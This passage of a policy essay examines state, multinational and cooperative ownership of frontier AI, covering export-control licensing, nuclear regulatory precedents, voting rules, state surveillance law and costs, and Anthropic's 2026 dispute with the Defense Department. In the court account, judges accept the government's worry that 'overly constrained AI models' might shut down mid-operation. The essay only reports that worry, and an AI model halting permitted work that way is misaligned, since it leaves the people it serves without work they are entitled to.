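### Enforcing the result

An owner can enforce a decision about its own model because it controls the servers, but a state needs a law to control other people's models. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have made permits mandatory without a statute, and the executive order rules out any licensing requirement.

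Commerce sent Anthropic a private letter saying it now needed a licence, a tool the department uses fairly regularly for chip exports to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the breadth of the order was unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covers the order. Export rules apply when someone releases technology to a foreigner, but a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could answer that access makes distillation possible, though the rules do not usually count potential access to technology as a release.

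No court had approved the order when Anthropic obeyed it. The company had government business to protect and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to comply whatever its lawyers thought of the order. A president can use this kind of pressure more easily than the other bodies that might decide. An agency has the fines and licences its statute provides, while a council of states has to ask its members' governments to act. A cooperative can expel a member or cut off an account. An assembly cannot enforce anything itself.

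### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its testing framework around 1 August. The order had not classified it, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and jointly proposed edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, so the largest developers helped write rules that their smaller competitors could not read.

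Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the text on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the non-profit's complaint that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight, which products companies could release and to which customers. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for publication. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, citing national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small site's summary of the government's index, lists a seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*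 reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

The White House denies that it oversees all new models, and said in a statement quoted by PBS that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of the Center for American Progress, also describes the result as involuntary licensing. Few of the critics object to the power itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statute. Bills in Congress could supply such a statute, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language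 to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Owner, promoter and regulator in one body

In this case the government was at least judging someone else's product. A minister in charge of a public developer would want its model to succeed. A release brings users and prestige immediately, while an accident may come years later or never. If that minister also sets the safety threshold, every strict decision delays their own project. The commission in the Sanders bill would have a milder version of this conflict, because it would own half of each company whose safety it was meant to protect.

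The United States has had such a conflict in nuclear energy. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project. The commission made the country's nuclear weapons, ran its nuclear laboratories and owned its nuclear fuel. In 1954, Congress also told it to encourage private nuclear power and to license the new plants for safety.

The two jobs conflicted. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the AEC found that a serious accident at one of the new, larger reactors could do far more damage than the commission's published study had estimated. The commission did not release their work until 1973. Small-scale tests in Idaho had also raised doubts about the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. The commission defended its standards for these systems in public hearings that began in 1972, but engineers from its own laboratories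 testified against those standards.

Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons production. People who want an independent AI regulator often cite this as a model. But the NRC, which regulated private reactors, got no general authority over the government's weapons plants, so the department that ran those plants continued to judge their safety. Many of them are now among the most contaminated sites in the country. In 1988, Congress added an outside safety board, which can make recommendations but cannot shut a plant down. A public AI developer would be in much the same position as the weapons plants, so copying the 1974 split would not be enough without a regulator that could stop the state's own project.

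AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that undermine the comparison. A reactor stays in one place and changes little for decades, while developers replace their models within months and users keep finding new capabilities in old ones. Engineers could calculate much of what happens when a reactor loses its coolant, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a model becomes dangerous. The NRC inherited experienced staff from the AEC, while most people who understand frontier models work for the companies. A town can keep a reactor out by rejecting it, but if a national regulator rejects a model, users may still be able to reach a similar one abroad.

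Separation can also make a regulator refuse too much, because it gets the blame for accidents but little credit for useful products. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High building costs and weak demand explain much of that, but Congress was worried enough in 2024 to tell the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. An AI regulator would probably need a similar instruction that still puts safety first.

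### Votes in a council of states

If several states owned a developer, its voting rules would determine which of them could allow or forbid a capability. Suppose six states pay 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent of its budget.

If votes are proportional to contributions and a decision needs two-thirds, the largest state, with 40 per cent, can block any decision alone. To approve one, it needs at least two partners, such as the states that pay 20 and 10 per cent. If each state has one vote and a decision needs four, the four smallest states can outvote the two largest, even though those two pay 60 per cent of the budget.

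| Voting rule | Can the largest state block alone? | Smallest group that can approve | Largest budget share that can lose a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution, two-thirds needed | Yes | Three states | 30% |
| One vote each, four of six needed | No | Four states | 60% |
| Two-thirds by contribution, or any five states | No | Three states | 40% |

CERN gives each member state one vote, so Germany has the same vote as Estonia, which pays well under 1 per cent of the budget. Most matters need a simple majority, but approving the budget takes two-thirds and admitting a new member takes unanimity. Members usually seek near-unanimity on other decisions too. Large states can accept equal votes because losing a vote about an accelerator does not threaten their security.

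Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, weighted votes by use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent, so it could block any decision. To pass fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 per cent, which meant some European support. If the members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. That was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but could not block them if all three countries voted with the United States.

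The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, ended the American veto. Under the text in JAXA's *Article IX*, no member of the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares. On a board of 25, any 22 governors could therefore overrule the United States. The last row of the table adapts this rule to six states, where the largest state would need one ally to block a decision.

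What happens when a vote fails matters as much as the number of votes required. If both releasing and withdrawing a model require a two-thirds majority weighted by contribution, the largest state can use its veto to keep a doubtful model off the market, but also to keep a dangerous one running. A safer charter would let two or three states take a model offline and require a large majority to restore it. Members would have to accept some false alarms, and perhaps limit how often each state could call for a shutdown.

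Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. Countries would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. It could win any simple-majority vote alone, but would need about another 15 per cent of the votes to reach two-thirds. The proposal also aims to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship with the help of AI. Giving that country a majority is hard to reconcile with this aim, unless the decisions that protect against dictatorship need other countries' votes. Supporters would probably reply that the United States would not join on weaker terms. Intelsat's history partly supports this, since the United States accepted a smaller share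 only after the system was working.

Intelsat is a weaker precedent for deciding which dangerous capabilities to permit than for sharing a commercial network. Its members voted on satellites and budgets, and their armed forces built separate systems. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have more important military uses and that the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. An American company also managed Intelsat in its early years. An AI project run the same way would leave one country's staff testing the models and reporting the results to everyone else.

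### The Baruch Plan

States have also tried to agree on rules for a technology they did consider vital to their security. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, license the rest and inspect every country. A country that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

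The Soviet Union rejected this. It wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, while Baruch proposed that it give them up in stages as the controls began to work. The Soviets also expected to lose most votes, because the United States had more allies in the United Nations. Without a veto, they would have had to trust a majority they saw as hostile. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never came into force. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

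A council for frontier AI would face the same difficulty if it included both the United States and China. The country with fewer allies would want a veto over punishment, and the other members would doubt the value of rules subject to that veto. Leaving China out would make agreement easier, but the council could not then restrain one of the two countries most able to build the models it considers dangerous.

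### Asking the public

Developers have run several trials in which ordinary people helped write rules for models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with wide support into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's version showed less bias on nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added a principle about disability from this work to the rules for a commercial model, Claude 3, but did not adopt the public's set as a whole.

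Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger exercise in the same year, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organisers compared participants' opinions before and after they read briefing material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods for public input. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people to rank answers from its models, then changed some of its written rules and declined to change others. In all of these trials, the company involved kept the final decision.

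The trials are fair evidence that people without technical training can agree on how a chatbot should behave, and that a developer can train a model on their answer. They are much weaker evidence that such people can make decisions about dangerous capabilities, because nobody asked the participants to decide whether a model should be able to attack networks, or to assess test results. An assembly that did so would face official secrecy. If the threshold and the tests are classified, randomly chosen citizens cannot see them without security clearance, and limiting the assembly to people with clearance would mean it was no longer randomly chosen from the public.

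Experts can judge whether a test is any good, but that gives them no authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Many of them also work for the developers or hope to. Nuclear regulation offers one way to separate the two judgements. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Anyone can have an opinion on whether that is too much, and engineers can then estimate whether a particular plant meets the goal.

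For frontier models, the estimates would be far less certain. One group of competent testers might put the chance of a serious attack at one in a thousand and another at one in twenty, and officials would still have to act. Citizens do not need to understand the tests to say what should happen when testers disagree. An assembly could decide in advance, for example, that a model stays off the market while independent testers disagree that widely, and how long developers should have to wait.

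## State ownership and surveillance

A state that offered a frontier model to the public could use it for surveillance in two ways. First, it could see what people type, which files they upload and what answers they receive. A state that didn't run the service would have to compel the company that did to provide this access. Second, it could have a model read the records that its agencies already hold or can buy. It wouldn't need to own a developer to do this, since it could rent or download a model.

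### What the operator can see

Encryption usually protects a message only on its way to the data centre. The server then decrypts it, because the chips need readable text to compute an answer, and the operator can keep a copy. People tell chatbots about symptoms, debts, quarrels and legal troubles in more detail than they would type into a search engine. An assistant that manages someone's email also sends the operator messages from people who never agreed to use it.

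Private AI companies can already see what users tell their models and can use it to improve their products or sell advertising, but only a state can arrest people, deport them or stop their benefits. Even if officials never looked, some users would probably hide things from a public model, which would make it worse at giving medical or legal advice.

### The price of reading everything

States have long collected more information than their staff could read. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of some 16 million, and relied on even more informers. Language models remove much of this limit because they can process the information with far fewer people.

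Suppose an agency collects 10,000 tokens a day on each of one million people. That is about 7,500 words per person, enough for someone's messages and emails and a log of the places and websites they visited. The total is

1,000,000 people × 10,000 tokens = 10 billion tokens a day

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, cost $0.50 per million input tokens when it launched in December 2025. At that price, reading 10 billion tokens a day costs $5,000. Writing a 100-token note each day on each of one million people, at $3 per million output tokens, adds $300. The total is about $1.9 million a year.

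Human readers at 250 words a minute would need half an hour a day for each person monitored, or 500,000 hours a day for a million people. This would take 62,500 readers working eight-hour shifts without a day off. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost over $3 billion a year, about 1,600 times as much as the model. Using the model to monitor all 340 million Americans would cost about $660 million a year, less than a tenth of the annual cost of a gigawatt of compute.

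The estimate leaves out the work of obtaining and storing the data, turning speech and images into text, and matching records from different databases to the right person. It also leaves out the work of dealing with mistakes. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning violence, and the model flags 90 of them along with 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 10,089 people, fewer than one in a hundred of whom would be planning violence. If each person took an hour to check, a single day's list would occupy about 1,260 analysts for an eight-hour day.

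An agency that wants to prevent attacks therefore still needs a lot of people to check the list. A government that wants to frighten its critics can bar everyone on the list from public jobs or foreign travel without checking, and the mistakes will frighten people too.

### American law when the state is the operator

US police who want to read someone's conversations with a privately owned chatbot normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also bars companies that serve the public from volunteering customers' messages to the government, except in cases such as emergencies. The Act probably covers chatbots, though courts have hardly tested this.

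If a federal agency ran the service, the government would already have the messages. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what agencies may do with records about citizens and permanent residents. But it lets one agency give those records to another for law enforcement if the head of the second agency asks in writing, so a written request could take the place of a warrant.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, would still apply to a public chatbot. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital in South Carolina that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police without their consent. A court might treat a public chatbot the same way. But the hospital had designed its tests with the police, and a judge could distinguish that from a chatbot that kept records for ordinary reasons.

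Foreigners would lose less, because they already have less protection. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the government compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court approves the general procedures each year. When a foreign target writes to an American, the government gets both sides of the exchange. A company can challenge such a demand in court, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2008 under an earlier law, but a government agency that ran the model would have little reason to do so.

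Public ownership would make almost no difference to data that the government buys. In 2018, the Supreme Court required a warrant before police could get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar information without a warrant from data brokers, which collect and resell personal data. The House of Representatives voted to end this practice in April 2024, but the Senate did not take up the bill. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI can assemble such scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. The American civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) filed a federal court brief on how much data the Defense Department and other agencies already collect.

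### German law on analysis

German law also restricts what the state may do with data after collecting it. In February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg law on automated police analysis and ordered Hesse, whose police used software from the American company Palantir, to rewrite a similar one. The judges reasoned that combining records the police already held could produce new knowledge about a person, so it was a separate intrusion that needed its own justification. The police must have stronger grounds when they use more data or more complex methods.

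The same court generally lets an authority reuse intrusively gathered data for a new purpose only if it could have collected the data for that purpose, so police could hardly search a public model's conversations to solve a petty theft. In 2020, the court also held that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from German intelligence services, whereas the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States. The German rules would still apply if the model's ownership changed, because they bind the state in whatever role it acts.

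### The telephone records programme

The NSA's bulk telephone programme, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in June 2013, is the best-documented American attempt to collect records on nearly everyone. Every day, phone companies gave the agency records of which numbers called which, when and for how long, but not of what people said. The NSA kept them for five years.

An NSA analyst who had a reasonable suspicion about a phone number could look up its contacts, their contacts and the contacts of those contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, these three steps would take in more than 420,000 numbers from one starting number. The NSA used 288 starting numbers in 2012.

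The board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A month earlier, a review group appointed by President Obama had concluded that the programme was not essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could have got the useful records with ordinary court orders.

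Congress ended bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower system in which the phone companies kept the records. The new system cost about $100 million over four years and gave the FBI new information only twice. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

The programme's failure doesn't prove that AI surveillance would fail too, because a model could examine every record instead of starting from 288 numbers. But the reviewers' main finding was that investigators seldom learned anything new from the records, and faster reading would not change that. The oversight board judged Section 702, which begins with chosen foreign targets, far more valuable. The programme's results are therefore weak support for reading everyone's data to prevent terrorism.

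### Facial recognition and protest in China

The evidence about governments that want to prevent protest is more worrying. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials suppress unrest, and whether their purchases help the companies that make it. It combines nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports.

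Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced protest, the economists used changes in the weather, which affects how much people protest but is outside officials' control. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, because officials bought it where they expected trouble. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually favours protest led to less protest than it did elsewhere. The result held when the economists allowed for differences in wealth between areas.

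The suppliers also gained, producing about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, including products for commercial customers. *AI-tocracy* thus describes a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases reduce unrest, and the contracts pay for better technology. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) is more tentative on the last step, suggesting that China's surveillance data could help its AI researchers, while censorship and control make them less creative.

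The weather comparison shows the direction of the effect better than its size. News reports miss many Chinese protests, and police who buy facial recognition may change their methods in other ways at the same time. The data also cover facial recognition rather than language models, which would analyze text. Chinese police face few legal limits on what they do with a match, so the effect could be much weaker in a country with independent courts.

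Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found a similar pattern with older technology. As Chinese counties gained digital surveillance, they arrested more activists and spent less on public services, presumably because officials who could identify their opponents had less need to please everyone else.

Many of the companies in *AI-tocracy* are private, and the government got what it wanted by buying from them. The American dispute of 2026 also arose from a government purchase, when one supplier put a condition on the sale.

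### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company let them use Claude for work it forbade ordinary customers, such as analysing foreign intelligence and attacking computer networks. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. DW quoted the department's spokesman as replying that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

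Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree. He said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", a category meant for saboteurs, or invoke a 1950 law to compel it to provide the model. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

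Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement. It allows "all lawful purposes", but an update on 2 March explicitly bans intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased data. The department's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that the models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI controls, so the company can check for violations.

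Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that the government can change the policies the contract cites, though OpenAI says the contract locks in their current versions. They also noted that a long-standing executive order lets agencies collect communications abroad that include Americans' data, and the word "intentional" might not cover such collection.

On 1 May, the department announced agreements with other suppliers for its classified networks. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) counts eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and complains that the department has published no meaningful information about the limits in their contracts. The companies accepted "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald.

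Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the designations. Lin noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and that the government was discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model during the case.

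A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that, under that law, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, simply because it shapes how each new version of its model behaves. The judges accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

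Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would accept it.

### How much a refusal can prevent

Anthropic's refusal made a private negotiation public, and OpenAI's more explicit wording followed within days. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the department still had other suppliers, and even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, held that it was free to choose among them.

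A company's refusal stops a government only if every other capable supplier also refuses. If each of eight companies had an 80 per cent chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all eight refused would be 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. In practice, companies watch one another, and the punishment of Anthropic gives the next company more reason to agree. Even if all eight refused, the department could download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips.

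Anthropic's prohibition was also weaker than the dispute made it seem. Lin found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a violation. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect if its staff can see enough of the classified work. OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to end the contract.

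There is also a reasonable objection to relying on companies at all. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses. Supporters of public ownership similarly say that unelected executives should not decide what a powerful model may do. Congress can forbid a lawful but dangerous use for every supplier at once. Until it does, private developers might refuse a state that depends on them, while a state with its own developer could be refused only by its own staff.

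### Sacks's warning and the reply

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, argued against state ownership in a post on X on 5 June 2026 (Ma, 2026). He was responding to Senator Sanders's proposal for half-public AI companies. Sacks acknowledged that the proposal also appealed to many on the right, but he warned of "Central Government AI".

The warning applies more to some kinds of public ownership than to others. A government that runs the chatbot its citizens use would have both a record of what they confide and the power to punish them. Owning half of a company's shares would not automatically give a government access to the company's servers, although the directors it appoints could press the managers to cooperate.

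Private ownership has not kept governments away from company data either. Documents Snowden leaked showed that the NSA collected communications from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies under Section 702. Private phone companies supplied the records for the bulk programme. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. On the day of Sacks's post, the White House promised to use AI for national security without "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Gizmodo called this caveat meaningless, and the wording does leave the government free to authorise any surveillance the law permits.

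Still, a private company can fight an order in court, publish the number of demands it receives or design its service so that it has little to hand over. It may do none of these things, but a ministry running a chatbot has much less reason to do them. Sacks is right that state operation would remove a barrier to surveillance, although the barrier is lower than his warning implies.

### Safeguards for a public model

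Rules governing a public developer could restore some of this protection, but they would protect people much less from AI that reads records held elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Against officials reading people's chats | Against AI reading other records |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ban on sharing | Stops lawful transfers to other agencies | Works only if it covers those records too |
| Separation from security agencies | Stops informal access | No effect |
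| Encrypted or local use | Stops even the operator from reading | No effect |
| Short retention | Limits what officials can look up later | Works only if it covers those records too |
| Outside audit | Exposes abuse afterwards | Exposes abuse if auditors can inspect every agency |

The American census has one of the strictest bans on sharing data. An employee who reveals someone's answers can go to prison for up to five years. But Congress suspended the confidentiality rules during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Tax records also have strong protection, but in 2025 the tax authority gave the immigration service the addresses of about 47,000 people. A federal judge halted the sharing that November as probably unlawful. A ban makes abuse slower and riskier for officials and gives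 victims grounds to sue, though often they can sue only after the data have been shared.

Separation would give the developer its own servers, staff and legal identity, outside the ministries that run the police and intelligence services. An interior minister could not then get someone's chats just by asking a colleague. The police could still get them with a warrant, which few people would oppose in a murder investigation. Secret orders are harder to defend, so the law could require the developer to contest them before a judge and publish how many it receives.

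Encryption and local use give the strongest protection because they do not depend on officials obeying a rule. A person who runs a small open-weight model on a laptop sends no data to anyone. The largest models need a data centre, but some chips can process data in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Before sending anything, the user's device checks that the server is running software that outsiders have been able to examine. Apple has used such a system for some of its AI features since 2024.

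A state could still order its developer to weaken the system. In early 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption from British users. A public developer that published its software could not easily weaken it without outsiders noticing.

Short retention periods protect past conversations, since nobody can search what the operator has deleted. They don't stop officials from copying new conversations as they arrive, and a court can override them. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a judge ordered it to keep them as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. The order applied to new chats until September 2025.

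Audits have changed official behaviour. The FBI may search Section 702 data for Americans' names, and reviewers found that it had wrongly looked up protesters and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, though one hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the earlier figure. But auditors need protection from the government they inspect. In January 2025, Trump dismissed three members of the oversight board that had reviewed the telephone programme, which left the board without a quorum.

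A government prepared to seize its own developer could ignore all of these rules. Sealed processing and quick deletion would best protect a public model's users from a more ordinary government, with the ban on sharing as a backup. None of these rules would restrain a police force that used a different model to analyse location data bought from a broker. To restrain it, Congress would have to require a warrant for purchased data and, as in Germany, specific grounds before an agency analyses records on large numbers of people. Both requirements would be worth having even if every frontier model remained privately owned, and Congress could attach them to the bill that funds a public one.

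## Cooperative and commons-governed models

At least one cooperative already runs its own AI models, though they are far from the frontier. READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, has more than 200 members, many of them archives, libraries and universities. Its service, Transkribus, turns images of old handwriting into text. EU research grants paid for much of the early development, and users now pay according to how much they process. The software needs little compute, and the members want roughly the same thing from it. A cooperative with a frontier model would need far more compute, and its members would want more varied things from the model.

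### Joining, paying and voting

The founders of a frontier AI cooperative would first have to decide who could join. Members could be the people who use the model, the people whose data trained it, its staff, or organisations such as hospitals and universities. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a classification of shared AI projects, describes data cooperatives that work like credit unions. Members pool their personal data, the cooperative analyses it, and they share the proceeds. These cooperatives typically lack the compute to do much with the data, so a frontier cooperative would also need money for compute.

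The one-gigawatt developer described earlier costs about $11.5 billion a year. Fifty million members could cover that with $230 each, slightly less than a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month. Five million members would have to pay $2,300 each.

Some members might bring chips, data or labour instead of money. If votes depended on the size of the contribution, a company that supplied a data centre would control the cooperative. It would be safer to give each member one vote and reward larger contributions with cheaper or faster service.

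Members would use the model on the cooperative's servers, and outsiders could do so at a higher price. If a member broke the rules, for instance by using the model for fraud, the cooperative could issue a warning, then slow the member's service, suspend it and finally expel the member. These penalties depend on the member needing the cooperative's servers. If the cooperative published the weights, an expelled member could download them and keep using the model elsewhere.

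### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared shared resources that their users had managed for generations with others that had failed. She found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share. These features apply better to some parts of an AI model than to others.

| Ostrom's principle | Training data | Compute | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
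| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Feasible for a private collection, hard for text from the web | Easy, since every user needs an account | None, since anyone can hold a copy |
| Rules suit local conditions, and benefits match contributions | Possible, but the value of one text is hard to measure | Computing time can follow contributions | Users need contribute nothing |
| Those affected can change the rules | Members can, but most writers of web text have no say | Possible, though public centres rarely allow it | Each holder makes their own rules |
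| Monitors answer to the users | Auditors can check where data came from | Operators can meter every job | Nobody sees what people do on their own machines |
| Penalties start small and rise | Members can lose access to the collection | Less time, then suspension, then expulsion | Only a lawsuit over the licence |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Mediation over consent and credit | An appeal to the allocation committee | No shared forum |
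| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Yes, within copyright and privacy law | Yes, within export controls | Yes, courts recognise open licences |
| Large systems work in layers | Local collections can feed a shared one | National centres can form a federation | Versions multiply with nothing above them |

Compute fits the commons model best because its operator can measure its use and deny access to it. But the same controls make compute easy for any owner to govern, including one that never consults its users. Garrido-Merchán calls the American NAIRR a "quasi-commons" because administrators decide who gets computing time. By that standard, most of the public computing programmes described earlier are state services that their users do not govern.

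Some datasets suit commons governance better than others. Garrido-Merchán contrasts Common Voice, whose speakers volunteer their recordings, with LAION-5B, a huge open collection of links to images that the German non-profit LAION gathered from the web. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version the next year, but it could not recall the copies people had downloaded or undo its use in training models.

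Published weights fail the first principle, and most of the other failures follow from that. A person who pays $230 a year gets the same file as a person who pays nothing. A fishing village can survive a few poachers, but the model commons would face unlimited free use from the day of release, so few people would pay for the next version.

A cooperative could restore some of the boundary between members and outsiders by keeping each new model on its servers for a year, available only to paying members, and then publishing it. This might work commercially, since models lose their lead quickly, but outsiders would have no access to the best version, which advocates of openness most want to share.

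Garrido-Merchán argues that weights can still belong to a commons because people have to host, document and maintain them, and their effort is limited. That limit is a good reason to organise the maintainers, but organising them does not give them control over the copies. His distinction between open access and a governed commons is more useful. Meta's Llama models were open access by this distinction, because anyone could download them but Meta alone decided what to build and when to stop. A governed commons would also give its community control over the data, the compute and the next version.

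### The cost of owning something together

Ostrom explains what keeps a shared resource going once its users have organised. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why they so seldom organise as owners of a firm. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he observed that investors, workers, suppliers and customers all deal with a firm, and that any of these groups could own it. Owners have to supervise managers, agree with one another and bear the risk of losses. Everyone else has to deal with a firm they do not control, which may overcharge or mislead them. The best owner is the group for which the total is lowest:

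total cost = cost of ownership for the owners + cost of contracting for everyone else

Farmers have often formed cooperatives where a single dairy or grain merchant would otherwise have set the price. Users of frontier models are now in a better position, because several companies compete for them and open-weight models limit what those companies can charge. Users would have a stronger reason to own a developer if one company pulled far ahead, but their cooperative would then have to spend more to catch up.

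Hansmann found that successful cooperatives usually have members with very similar interests. A frontier cooperative would struggle with this. Suppose a third of its members are hospitals, a third are software firms and a third are newspapers, and it can afford one improvement:

- Hospitals prefer reliability, then lower prices, then better coding.
- Software firms prefer better coding, then reliability, then lower prices.
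- Newspapers prefer lower prices, then better coding, then reliability.

Suppose two-thirds of a cooperative's members prefer better reliability to lower prices, two-thirds prefer lower prices to better coding, and two-thirds prefer better coding to better reliability. Whatever the cooperative chooses, a majority would prefer another option, and the result depends on who sets the order of the votes. Shareholders disagree too, but nearly all of them want the shares to gain value.

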